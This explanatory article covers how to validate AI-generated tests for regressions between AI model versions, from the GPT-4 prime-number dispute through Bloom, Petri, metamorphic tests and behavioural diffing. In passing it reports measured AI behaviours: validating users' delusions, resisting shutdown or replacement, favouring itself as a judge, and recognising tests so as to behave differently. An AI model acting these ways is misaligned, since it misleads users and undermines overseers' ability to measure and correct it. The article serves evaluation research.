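# Validity of automatically generated tests for regressions between AI model versions

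## What is a regression between model versions, and when is a test for one valid?

A regression between model versions is a change for the worse in a specified behaviour when a developer replaces one version of an AI model with another. The term comes from software engineering and is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, regress easily because their developers keep revising them, often through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning that improves one kind of response can worsen another that nobody was checking. Developers therefore compare a new version with the old one before release, and they increasingly use other AI models to write the test situations, play the user and score the answers. Whether such a comparison finds the changes that matter depends heavily on how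 the test is composed, as became clear in an argument about GPT-4 in the summer of 2023.

### The prime-number dispute

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by asking each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, 2023), and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

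All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score full marks by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without testing any divisors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers from the same range. Each was the product of two primes and had no factor below 30, so its last digit did not reveal the answer. The March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. Even when a model listed the divisors to test, it usually answered without testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally poor at the task and that only the default answer had changed. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that the later fine-tuning data might have contained fewer primes, but this is a guess because OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed.

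Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their paper to test composite numbers as well as primes. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. But their composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because they included numbers that end in 0 or 5, such as 16,450 and 9,175. The March version correctly rejected both of these. If the revised set held equal numbers of primes and composites, and the results on primes did not change, the March version must have got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them.

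So between the same two models, the score falls by 95 points on primes alone, 33 points on primes mixed with ordinary composites, and almost nothing on primes mixed with composites that lack small factors. All three figures may be correct, because they cover different ranges of inputs. The mistake was to treat the first as a measure of mathematical ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the mistake to confusing capability with behaviour. A capability is something the model can do given some prompt, while its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning easily changes behaviour and can hide a capability without removing it. They think such a change could still cause harm, because people build working habits and products around the way a model responds, and these can fail when the responses change, even if the model keeps the capability.

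### The quantity a test has to estimate

Some fixed terms help to keep such questions apart. The *incumbent* is the version now in use, and the *candidate* is the version that may replace it. The *target behaviour* is whatever the developer wants to measure, for instance flattering the user, or claiming to have used a tool that the model never called. The *behaviour rate* is the share of test transcripts in which the scorer marks the target behaviour as present. The quantity of interest is then a difference:

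D = candidate's behaviour rate − incumbent's behaviour rate, over the same stated range of inputs.

A positive D is a regression if the behaviour is unwanted, and a negative D is a regression if it is wanted. D is defined by the true rates, which a test can only estimate from a sample of inputs with an imperfect scorer. D has no definite value unless the range of inputs is specified. Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether such a model is getting better or worse.

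Someone has to decide beforehand which changes count as worse, because the sign of D does not show this and many changes are neutral. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. They found that the share of answers containing a formatted table had gone from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, a change that some readers will like and others will not. A change of format can also do damage. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had two versions of GPT-4 solve 50 programming problems and submitted the replies, unedited, to an automatic checker. It accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the checker could not run. With those marks removed, 70% of the June version's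 solutions were correct, compared with 52% of the March version's. The update was therefore a severe regression for a customer whose software runs the model's output directly, but an improvement for a programmer who copies code out of a chat window.

### Net change and negative flips

D is a net figure, so it can be zero even when the two versions behave differently on many inputs. A *negative flip* is an input that the incumbent handles well and the candidate handles badly; a *positive flip* is the reverse. When the target behaviour is a correct answer, D equals the share of inputs that are positive flips minus the share that are negative flips.

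The term "negative flip", for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, comes from image classification. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks of identical design that differed only in their random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the flips divide evenly, replacing one network with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the images and corrects errors on another 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on about 3% of the images. Yan and colleagues gave the example of software for a photo collection, whose owner notices each new mistake on an old picture and is little reassured by the average accuracy.

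Language models behave the same way. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied successive releases of open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two generations of a Chinese model family, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new one named the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems included in the analysis, depending on the pair of versions, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old ones had solved. Figures like these can have different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all inputs, whereas Sheng and Lu divide by the inputs that the old version got right, which turns 5.2% in the example above into 6.6%.

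Flips matter more, beyond their effect on the net change, when they are concentrated in one type of input, such as one language or one kind of legal question. They are then a regression on that type of input, which an average over a wider range of inputs hides. When flips are scattered at random, a user loses some answers but gains others of similar value.

### Why models write the tests

Whether a number is prime can be checked against a known answer, but testing for flattery or deception requires invented situations and someone to read the replies. People used to do both jobs by hand, which was too slow for frequent releases or a long list of behaviours. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, had language models write large sets of short questions about a model's stated views and habits, used a model to discard the poor ones, and asked crowdworkers to check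 samples of the rest. Later systems generate whole *scenarios*, which are test situations with instructions, user messages and sometimes simulated tools. An *evaluator model* writes the scenario or plays the user and the tools, and a *judge*, also a model, reads the transcript and decides whether the target behaviour is present. A developer can describe a new worry in a paragraph and soon have hundreds of conversations that test for it. However, models now carry out most of the steps at which a person might have noticed a flaw in the test, such as every number in it being prime.

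### Three conditions for validity

Psychologists developed the vocabulary of validity for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality, and AI researchers have borrowed it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines a test as having *construct validity* if it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Content validity* is a narrower kind, which requires the test material to represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds *criterion validity*, a correlation between the score and some external criterion, and its predictive form, in which the score predicts performance in deployment. A regression test needs a version of each. Its inputs must cover the behaviour, its score must track the behaviour in both models, and the measured difference must predict the difference in use.

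The test that used only prime numbers failed on coverage. Its scoring was correct, because whether a number is prime is a matter of fact and the models' answers were unambiguous. Poor coverage is harder to notice when a model writes a hundred scenarios about flattery and every one involves a user asking for praise of a poem. The resulting rate may be accurate for poems, but it doesn't measure flattery in medical advice, and generating more scenarios of the same kind won't fix that.

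Tracking is harder to establish when the scorer is a judge. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of transcripts with the target behaviour that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. Neither is ever perfect, so both versions' measured behaviour rates will be somewhat wrong, but this is often tolerable in a comparison. Schultzberg (2026) illustrates why in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, using a customer-support agent whose target behaviour is a good reply. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the candidate is truly two points better than the incumbent.

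| | Incumbent | Candidate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of good replies | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 |
| Judge equally accurate on both models | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 |
| Judge three points less sensitive to the candidate | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |

In the second row, both rates are more than four points too low, but by nearly the same amount, so most of the error cancels in the subtraction. The measured difference has the right sign but is only 85% of the true difference. This shrinkage makes small regressions harder to tell from noise, but it cannot turn an improvement into a regression. In the third row, the judge misses slightly more of the candidate's good replies than of the incumbent's, so a real improvement appears as a small loss. Running more scenarios makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows the margin of error around a wrong value.

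The main danger in a comparison is that the scorer's error differs between the two versions, and high overall accuracy offers little protection against this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic scorer with an F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, of 0.916 out of 1. The study compared two ways of prompting models, but the same arithmetic applies to two versions. The scorer measured a difference of 9.3 points in the rate of unsupported claims, while a separate and more careful model rater measured 2.3 points, which is compatible with no difference.

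There is also evidence that the inequality tends to favour the candidate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents, which are models that edit a program to fix a reported fault. It compared three judges' verdicts with the results of running each program's own tests. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. One update left the true success rate roughly unchanged (−0.4 points, give or take about five), but two of the judges scored it as a gain of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across the 35 agents in the study, the judges accepted failed repairs more often when a more capable agent had written them, presumably because a strong agent's failures look more like successes. The candidate is usually the more capable of the two models, so a judge with this weakness will be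 too lenient on the failures that a regression test is meant to find. None of the 20 updates made the agent significantly worse, so the study cannot show how often this leniency would hide a regression.

The last condition, prediction, can fail even when the first two hold for the scenarios tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, criticises most pre-release safety tests for covering too little, using unrepresentative prompts and being easy to recognise as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it does with real users, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. If the candidate recognises tests better than the incumbent does, it may look improved when its behaviour in use has not changed.

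Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, adds that a decision to release needs evidence that *changes* in the test result have gone along with changes in the outcome that matters, over a series of comparable past updates. Ordinary checks of a test don't provide this evidence. Agreement between a judge and human readers shows that the judge reads single replies well, and agreement between a benchmark's ranking of models and people's preferences shows that the benchmark can tell very different models apart. Biomarkers in medicine have the same limitation. A blood value may correlate with survival from patient to patient, and a drug that changes the value may still fail to prolong life. Schultzberg illustrates the problem with 183 experiments on newspaper-style headlines, in which a judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings were precise, but changes in them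 accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch between clarity and clicks partly to show that a precise measurement can be useless for a particular decision.

### Planted and natural regressions

Sensitivity and specificity apply to a whole test as well as to its judge. For the whole test, sensitivity is the share of real regressions it flags, and specificity is the share of sound updates it does not flag. Estimating sensitivity requires a set of updates known to contain regressions. *Natural regressions*, the unintended products of ordinary training, configuration or serving changes, are a poor source because they are unlabelled and the known ones are those that somebody has already caught. Researchers therefore usually create their own. A *planted regression* is a behavioural change that researchers deliberately put into a model to see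 whether a test finds it, and a *model organism* is a model that they have prompted or trained to show a known behaviour.

Kempf and colleagues studied *behavioural diffing*, which compares the outputs of two models to find differences that nobody specified in advance. They tested it both on models with known differences and on two versions of Gemini. For the known differences, they took one model trained to give risky financial advice and another trained to assume silently that the user is a woman, and compared each with its original on prompts from real conversations. Both of their methods found the harmful advice, but neither found the assumption about gender. A later look at the data showed that few of the prompts gave the model any occasion to reveal it. Because they knew what the model had been trained to do, they could count this as a miss and trace it to poor coverage. They had no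 such knowledge of how the two Gemini versions differed. They confirmed by counting that tables and mathematical notation had become more common, but they could not tell what other differences their methods had missed.

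## How is a test for a named behaviour generated and run on both models?

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic for developers who already know which behaviour worries them. The tool builds and runs a test for that behaviour in four stages. The paper reports measurements of four behaviours on 16 models, including delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality.

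### From a description to a behaviour rate

The researcher starts with a configuration file, which Bloom's developers call a seed. It contains the description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the model for each stage, and settings such as the length of the conversations. For delusional sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues supplied two real examples about health and limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one user message and one reply). They did not let the tested models reason before answering. They used Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, for every stage.

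In the first stage, *understanding*, Opus 4.1 reads the description and the examples and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour arises, why it matters and what happened in each example. Bloom passes this account to the later stages to keep them on the subject. The account also makes refusals less likely, since a model may decline an unexplained request to play a deluded user.

*Ideation* turns the account into scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user, the system prompt (standing instructions that the tested model receives before the conversation) and a way the behaviour might appear. For instance, the user might believe in a telepathic link with a pet. A diversity setting controls how many scenarios are distinct. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 contains ten separate ideas and four small variations on each, so it tests a narrower range of situations than its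 size suggests. Some generated scenarios are also poor tests. For *Fig* (2026), a newer generator that builds its tests as games, two people rated 30 scenarios on whether each offered a meaningful opportunity for the behaviour, a genuine alternative and enough evidence to judge. Of their 60 ratings, 54 were favourable.

During *rollout*, the evaluator model plays the user. It writes the system prompt and the first message, then writes each later message in response to the tested model's last reply. If that reply gently questions the dog's telepathy, the evaluator might describe a day when the dog came before anyone called it. The conversation stops after five turns, or earlier if the tested model has already shown the behaviour. Because the evaluator steers the conversation towards sycophancy, the measured rate may be far higher than the rate ordinary users encounter.

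In the last stage, *judgment*, the judge reads each transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. To calculate the behaviour rate, Bloom counts the behaviour as present when the score is 7 or more. The judge can also score secondary qualities, such as realism, and another model writes a report on the whole suite.

Gupta and colleagues generated three suites for every model and behaviour and ran 100 conversations in each suite. For delusional sycophancy, Anthropic reports rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing two versions from one family gives the kind of difference needed for a release decision. The rate of self-preservation, which here means resisting shutdown or replacement, was 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for the preview of Gemini 3 Pro, so D was −80 points.

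The threshold hides some changes and exaggerates others. If a candidate's typical score rises from 3 to 6, the behaviour rate does not change, but if many transcripts rise from 6 to 7, the result looks like a sudden regression. Bloom can also report the average score, which would show the actual size of both changes.

### Petri and the newer Bloom

Anthropic released a related tool for exploration, Petri, in October 2025. A person writes a short brief for each scenario, an evaluator model (the "auditor") carries it out, and a judge scores the transcript on many qualities. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, which helps it find surprising behaviour but makes it harder to tell from the results how often that behaviour occurs. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

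Developers also use Petri to compare models. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 briefs on every model and three judges scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per model on each quality. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on how many of the briefs could bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. This is less of a problem when testing whether a candidate is worse than an incumbent. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was "a slight regression" from an earlier model on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated behavioural audit.

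In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation software. The third version of Petri incorporates Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* comes with more than 20 predefined behaviours, including delusional sycophancy, and saves the scenarios it generates as text files that developers can read, correct and reuse. It also generates a scoring guide for each behaviour, with separate descriptions for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. In the original Bloom, a score of 7 was enough to count a behaviour as present, but in Petri Bloom it falls in the 5–7 band, below the top band, so rates from the two versions are not interchangeable.

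### Fresh scenarios or fixed prompts

How much of the test the two models share matters most for comparing versions. The original Bloom produces different scenarios each time it runs, even from the same configuration file, and the conversations diverge further as the evaluator responds to each reply. The incumbent might face a man who believes his cat sends him messages, while the candidate faces a woman who thinks her neighbours are actors. Much of this chance variation averages out over 100 scenarios. But the two models share no scenarios, so the developer cannot count negative flips or check how the incumbent handled a scenario the candidate failed.

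Fixed prompts remove the problem. A researcher can tell Bloom to write exact single-turn prompts and use them word for word with every model. Sheng and Lu went further in their study of negative flips on questions with known answers: they also made each model choose the most probable next word fragment at every step, so that the same prompt gives the same reply and every flip is reproducible. (Users normally receive replies with some randomness in them, so a flip found this way may not occur every time in use.)

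A fixed prompt cannot adapt to the model's replies, however, and scripting later turns in advance does not work well. For example, a second message that thanks the model for believing the user makes sense only if the model has just said that it does. Single-turn tests can also understate or overstate a behaviour. A model that resists pressure in the first message may yield to it by the fourth. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favour themselves in contests they are supposed to judge neutrally, and found that the rate tended to fall in conversations longer than one turn because the model had a chance to take back a biased first answer.

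An intermediate design keeps the scenarios fixed and lets the conversations adapt. Petri 2.0 worked this way, and Meridian Labs recommends Petri Bloom, which stores its scenarios, for reproducible comparisons between models. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also simulates each scenario afresh for every model, and uses a single judge for all of them. The judge sees the conversation but not the scenario's specification or the simulated user's instructions, so it cannot base its score on what the scenario was supposed to provoke. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which compared 24 models and drew some of its scenarios from Bloom's first two stages, also limits how the conversations adapt. Some of its user messages depend on written conditions that are the same for every model, though the messages each model receives may differ. For example, an escalation follows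 only if the model has already shown some weakness.

This intermediate design seems the best default for testing conduct in conversation. Some of the remaining divergence comes from the models' own replies and should count in the comparison, since real conversations also take a different course when the model changes. Running each scenario several times with each version reduces the effect of the evaluator's improvisation, which should not count. A distortion that is harder to remove arises when the evaluator pushes until it succeeds. It will then push longer against the more resistant version, which can make the two versions look more alike than they would under equal pressure.

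### What must stay the same

Using the same scenarios for both models is of little use if something else in the test changes between the two runs. The scenarios themselves depend strongly on which model writes them. Gupta and colleagues had several models write 100 political questions each from the same definition of political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral in tone, while Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant than any of the others. The model that plays the user, called the evaluator, also affects the result. With the scenarios held constant, Gupta and colleagues tested a model instructed to grow steadily more cheerful. The gap between this model and its normal version was about six points on the ten-point scale with three of the evaluators, but only one point with GPT-5.

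Changing a single setting can change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, varied one setting at a time, and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluator reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed. A large difference between versions may still appear with a different evaluator, but regression tests often look for small differences.

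Upgrading the judge between runs causes a similar problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. When Meta's Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 as the judge, 6.7% of the older model's correct verdicts became wrong. Switching back made 21.8% of the newer model's correct verdicts wrong. A developer who scored the incumbent with the old judge and the candidate with the new one would attribute such changes to the candidate. Using the same judge version for both runs prevents this, but that judge can still be more lenient with one of the tested versions than the other, as Li found for coding agents.

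The testing software also belongs on the list. According to Meridian Labs, when a judge refuses to score a transcript, Petri 3.0.6 and later versions keep the transcript and record an empty result, while in earlier versions the refusal crashed that run. If judges refuse most often on the most alarming transcripts, the missing scores will make the model version that produced more of those transcripts look better than it is, so the developer needs to count refusals for each model version.

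How much a tested model is allowed to reason can affect its results. Gupta and colleagues found that extra room to reason made Claude Sonnet 4 favour itself less, and that it also made a notable difference to delusional sycophancy. To measure the effect of the new training, the developer should give both versions the same allowance. If the candidate will ship with a different allowance or a new system prompt, the developer should also compare the versions with each one's own settings, because those are what users will get. Dish, an add-on to Petri, can run tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software, partly so that the model is less likely to recognise the test.

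Finally, the developer should rerun the incumbent rather than reuse its old scores. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update hosted models without an explicit change of version, so last quarter's scores may describe a model that nobody can use any more. A hosted evaluator or judge can change in the same way, and running both versions in the same period at least exposes them to the same evaluator and judge.

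A developer can keep a small permanent set of tests and generate new scenarios for each release, provided that both model versions run on the new ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of core cases and past failures, to run whenever the model, the prompts or the reference documents change. Rerunning the same cases gives a continuous record, but Gupta and colleagues warn that tests lose validity as they leak into training data or as models become too capable for them.

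### Transforming inputs whose answers are known

Some tests need neither an evaluator model nor a judge. If a spam filter catches a message offering a free iPhone, it should also catch the same message offering a free smartphone. Software engineers call this a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output should respond to a particular change in the input. Usually the output should stay the same, but sometimes it should reverse, as when someone inserts "not" into a favourable film review.

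Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, use such relations to compare successive versions of text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories. Alteron takes labelled examples, transforms them by fixed rules, discards pairs that fail automatic checks and stores the rest for every later comparison. Both versions classify the original and the transformed texts. For each relation, Alteron then computes:

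change in pass rate = candidate's pass rate − incumbent's pass rate, on originals that both versions classify correctly.

A drop beyond a set threshold raises a flag, which blocks the release if the developer has marked that relation as serious. The comparison uses only originals that both models answer correctly, which separates stability from accuracy. This excludes every original that the candidate newly gets wrong, so Alteron reports the change in accuracy separately. Reusing the incumbent's stored results is reasonable here because the developer holds the model's files and the test inputs never change.

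Hossain and colleagues tested a classifier of the BERT family, a type of language model much smaller than a chatbot, over three updates. They retrained it, then distilled it (trained a smaller model to imitate it), then quantised the result (stored its numbers at lower precision). These updates gave 81 comparisons across several datasets. Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them release-blocking. All 16 came from the relations that alter only the surface of a text by adding spaces, changing capitals or introducing typing errors. Distillation produced the most flags and quantisation only one.

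The most detailed example is a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that stayed the same when spaces were inserted fell from 69% to 45%, over 7,513 examples. The fall is too large to be explained by chance, but it may reveal less about retraining than it appears to. With three possible answers, 46% is not far above guessing, and a classifier that favours one answer whatever the input will easily pass this kind of test. The original model may therefore have been stable partly because its answers depended so little on the sentences.

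Hossain and colleagues did not independently confirm the flags. They did not check whether the flagged changes caused problems in use, or retrain the same model from several random starting points to see how many flags would arise without any intended change. The label "release-blocking" reflects only the severity that the tool's configuration assigns to a relation. In their study of eight people, seven correctly named the relation that had blocked a release, but this tested only whether people could read the report. The flags record measured falls in stability, and whether those falls matter depends on how often real inputs contain stray spaces and typing errors.

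### Running the code

A computer can check programs more directly, by running them. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compares the Python code that an incumbent and a candidate model write for the same tasks, with ten attempts per task from each. It checks whether each program is correct using unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. An automatic code checker looks for faults such as syntax errors and missing imports (failures to load a library the program needs). For tasks that both models solve, ReCatcher also measures running time and memory use.

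Abbassi and colleagues applied it to six updates, using two sets of tasks. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval's short algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that use software libraries. The table shows the change in the share of incorrect programs, in percentage points, so a positive figure is a regression.

| Update | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | −1.95 | −3.41 |
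| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | +18.72 | −6.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on Kotlin | −14.94 | −9.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged with other coding models | −25.98 | −1.95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | −4.15 | +12.19 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | −3.48 | −11.39 |

Two of the six updates are regressions on one set of tasks and improvements on the other, so a developer who tested on only one set would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other kind of work.

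The counts of particular faults help to explain the GPT-4o result. On BigCodeBench, the rate of missing imports rose by 52 points from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and a program without its imports usually fails. The rate then fell by 28 points with GPT-4o-mini, which also recovered nearly all the lost correctness. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller and cheaper model and is unlikely to be the better programmer, so GPT-4o's result probably reflects a tendency to leave out imports rather than a loss of capability. The checker also found a regression that the totals do not show. Fine-tuning CodeLlama on Kotlin slightly reduced the number of incorrect Python programs on HumanEval+ but raised the rate of syntax errors by 13 points.

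Abbassi and colleagues report "up to 80% performance degradation" in execution time for GPT-4o-mini. By their definition, this means its programs were significantly slower on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks. The figure does not measure how much slower they were. The researchers had no large inputs to test with, so some of the differences may be too small for a user to notice.

They also tried using a model to judge correctness. GPT-4o-mini read 3,226 programs written by CodeLlama and its fine-tuned version, together with the unit tests. Its verdicts implied a regression of 3.0 points, whereas running the tests had shown an improvement of 2.0. It caught only 40% of the incorrect programs. For example, it approved a function that should have listed every beginning of a word, from the first letter to the whole word, but also returned an empty string. Today's judges are far stronger, but there is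 little reason to rely on a model's opinion of a program that a computer can run. Gupta and colleagues also advise against using Bloom for questions of objective correctness, such as whether code works.

A unit test, however, cannot determine whether a reply encouraged someone's belief in a telepathic dog. Transformations can help a little. Petri Bloom can vary a scenario by changing the user's name or adding emotional pressure, so the developer can check whether the model behaves consistently. But consistency is only part of what the developer wants to know, since a model could endorse the delusion in every variation.

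## How are changes found that nobody thought to test for?

Behavioural diffing can find changes in behaviour that nobody named in advance. The developer collects replies from both versions to the same prompts, looks for differences between the two sets, and then names what has changed. This can reveal that an update has altered how the model writes about politics or whether it finishes its sentences, which a test for flattery would miss. The method is named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program an update has changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to a programmer approving an update after reading only the 50 lines that changed, out of a million.

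Replies from language models are harder to compare than lines of code. Models generate text partly at random, so even one model rarely gives the same reply twice, and a list of changed words would include nearly every word. A diffing method has to generalise from many pairs of replies to a statement such as "the candidate gives shorter answers", and it is easy to generalise wrongly.

### Proposing a difference and testing it blind

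Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have one model propose differences and another test them. They first group a bank of prompts by topic. One bank, Persona, already has 135 groups of statements, each about a trait such as agreeableness, and the prompts ask the model whether it would say them. The other two banks are BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For these, software converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and gathers similar prompts into 50 groups for BOLD and 15 for TruthfulQA. Both model versions then answer the same prompts under the same settings.

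For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 replies from each version and describes how they differ in no more than 100 words. This sample is small, and a model asked for a difference will usually describe one even if none exists. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, therefore tests the description. It is given the description, a prompt and one reply, but not the name of the version that wrote the reply. It then scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits what the description says about the incumbent. The test uses only prompts that GPT-5 was not shown, so a description that fits only the replies GPT-5 read should fail.

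The test produces an *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the incumbent scores higher than a randomly chosen reply from the other version, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the description doesn't help tell the versions apart, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. With an AUC of 0.74, the description puts about three in four pairs in the right order.

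A useless description can still score above 0.5 by luck. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the scores, gives the *p-value*, the probability that a useless description would have an AUC at least as high as the one observed. For N replies, half from each version, the AUC of a useless description varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3N). With 120 replies, it exceeds 0.587 in one test out of twenty. With 400 replies, that threshold falls to 0.547, so a larger test can confirm a smaller difference.

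### Why many tests need a stricter threshold

A 5% chance of a false alarm may be acceptable when there is only one test. But suppose a developer tests 20 independent behaviours, none of which has changed, and flags any with a p-value below 5%. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. With 135 groups, the developer should expect about seven false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to tests for named behaviours, including the twenty or so that come with Petri Bloom.

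The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5%, but it misses many real differences. Pope and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported, to 5%.

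The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on up to 0.05. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and reports the differences for that p-value and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The developer would report four differences without correction, one with Bonferroni and three with Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.006 is below its limit of 0.0075 but 0.03 is above its limit of 0.01. If nothing has changed between the versions, any reported difference is false, and the procedure has about a 5% chance of reporting at least one.

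### Three modified models

Pope and colleagues applied the method to three real modifications of small open models from Meta's Llama family: training on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (*reasoning distillation*), altering ten facts by directly changing the model's internal numbers (*knowledge editing*), and fine-tuning to forget Harry Potter (*unlearning*). The table shows how many descriptions passed the corrected test, averaged over three runs, and, in brackets, the mean AUC of the passing descriptions.

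| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.740) | 25.3 (0.703) | 12.7 (0.707) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.626) | 37.3 (0.709) | 12.7 (0.705) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 (0.588) | 0.7 (0.578) |

These counts can include the same change many times, because GPT-5 writes one description per group and some changes affect every topic. In many of the 108 descriptions, GPT-5 repeats in different words that the distilled model stays on topic, reasons step by step and mentions that it is an AI. A description can also pass when only part of it is right, because the test measures whether the whole description helps to identify the model and does not check each clause.

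One of the ten knowledge edits taught the model that Abel Seyler, a theatre director, died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. As a side effect, the model tended to describe film and television actors as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The description of this change had an AUC of 0.877 on the group of prompts where GPT-5 found it, but only 0.555 on prompts from other groups, so an average over all topics would have largely hidden the change. The usual way of scoring Persona, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word, also showed almost no change. Those probabilities moved by about 1.5 points on average, although 41 descriptions of the longer replies to the same statements passed the test.

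The unlearning result on Persona is a rough negative control. The pipeline could have reported a false difference 135 times in each run but confirmed none, and the mean AUC of the proposals was 0.50. The same two models did differ on BOLD, where the modified model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong occupation. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, and together they suggest a mild but general loss of factual detail. A developer who used only Persona would have missed this loss and concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

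A count of zero also does not rule out small changes. Under the approximation Pope and colleagues use for planning, a single real difference among 135 proposals needs an AUC of about 0.598 to pass, even with the 400 replies per description they used for unlearning. The confirmed differences on BOLD averaged 0.588, but they passed because there were about ten of them, and the Benjamini–Hochberg limit loosens as the number of small p-values grows. A single difference of that size on Persona would probably have gone unreported.

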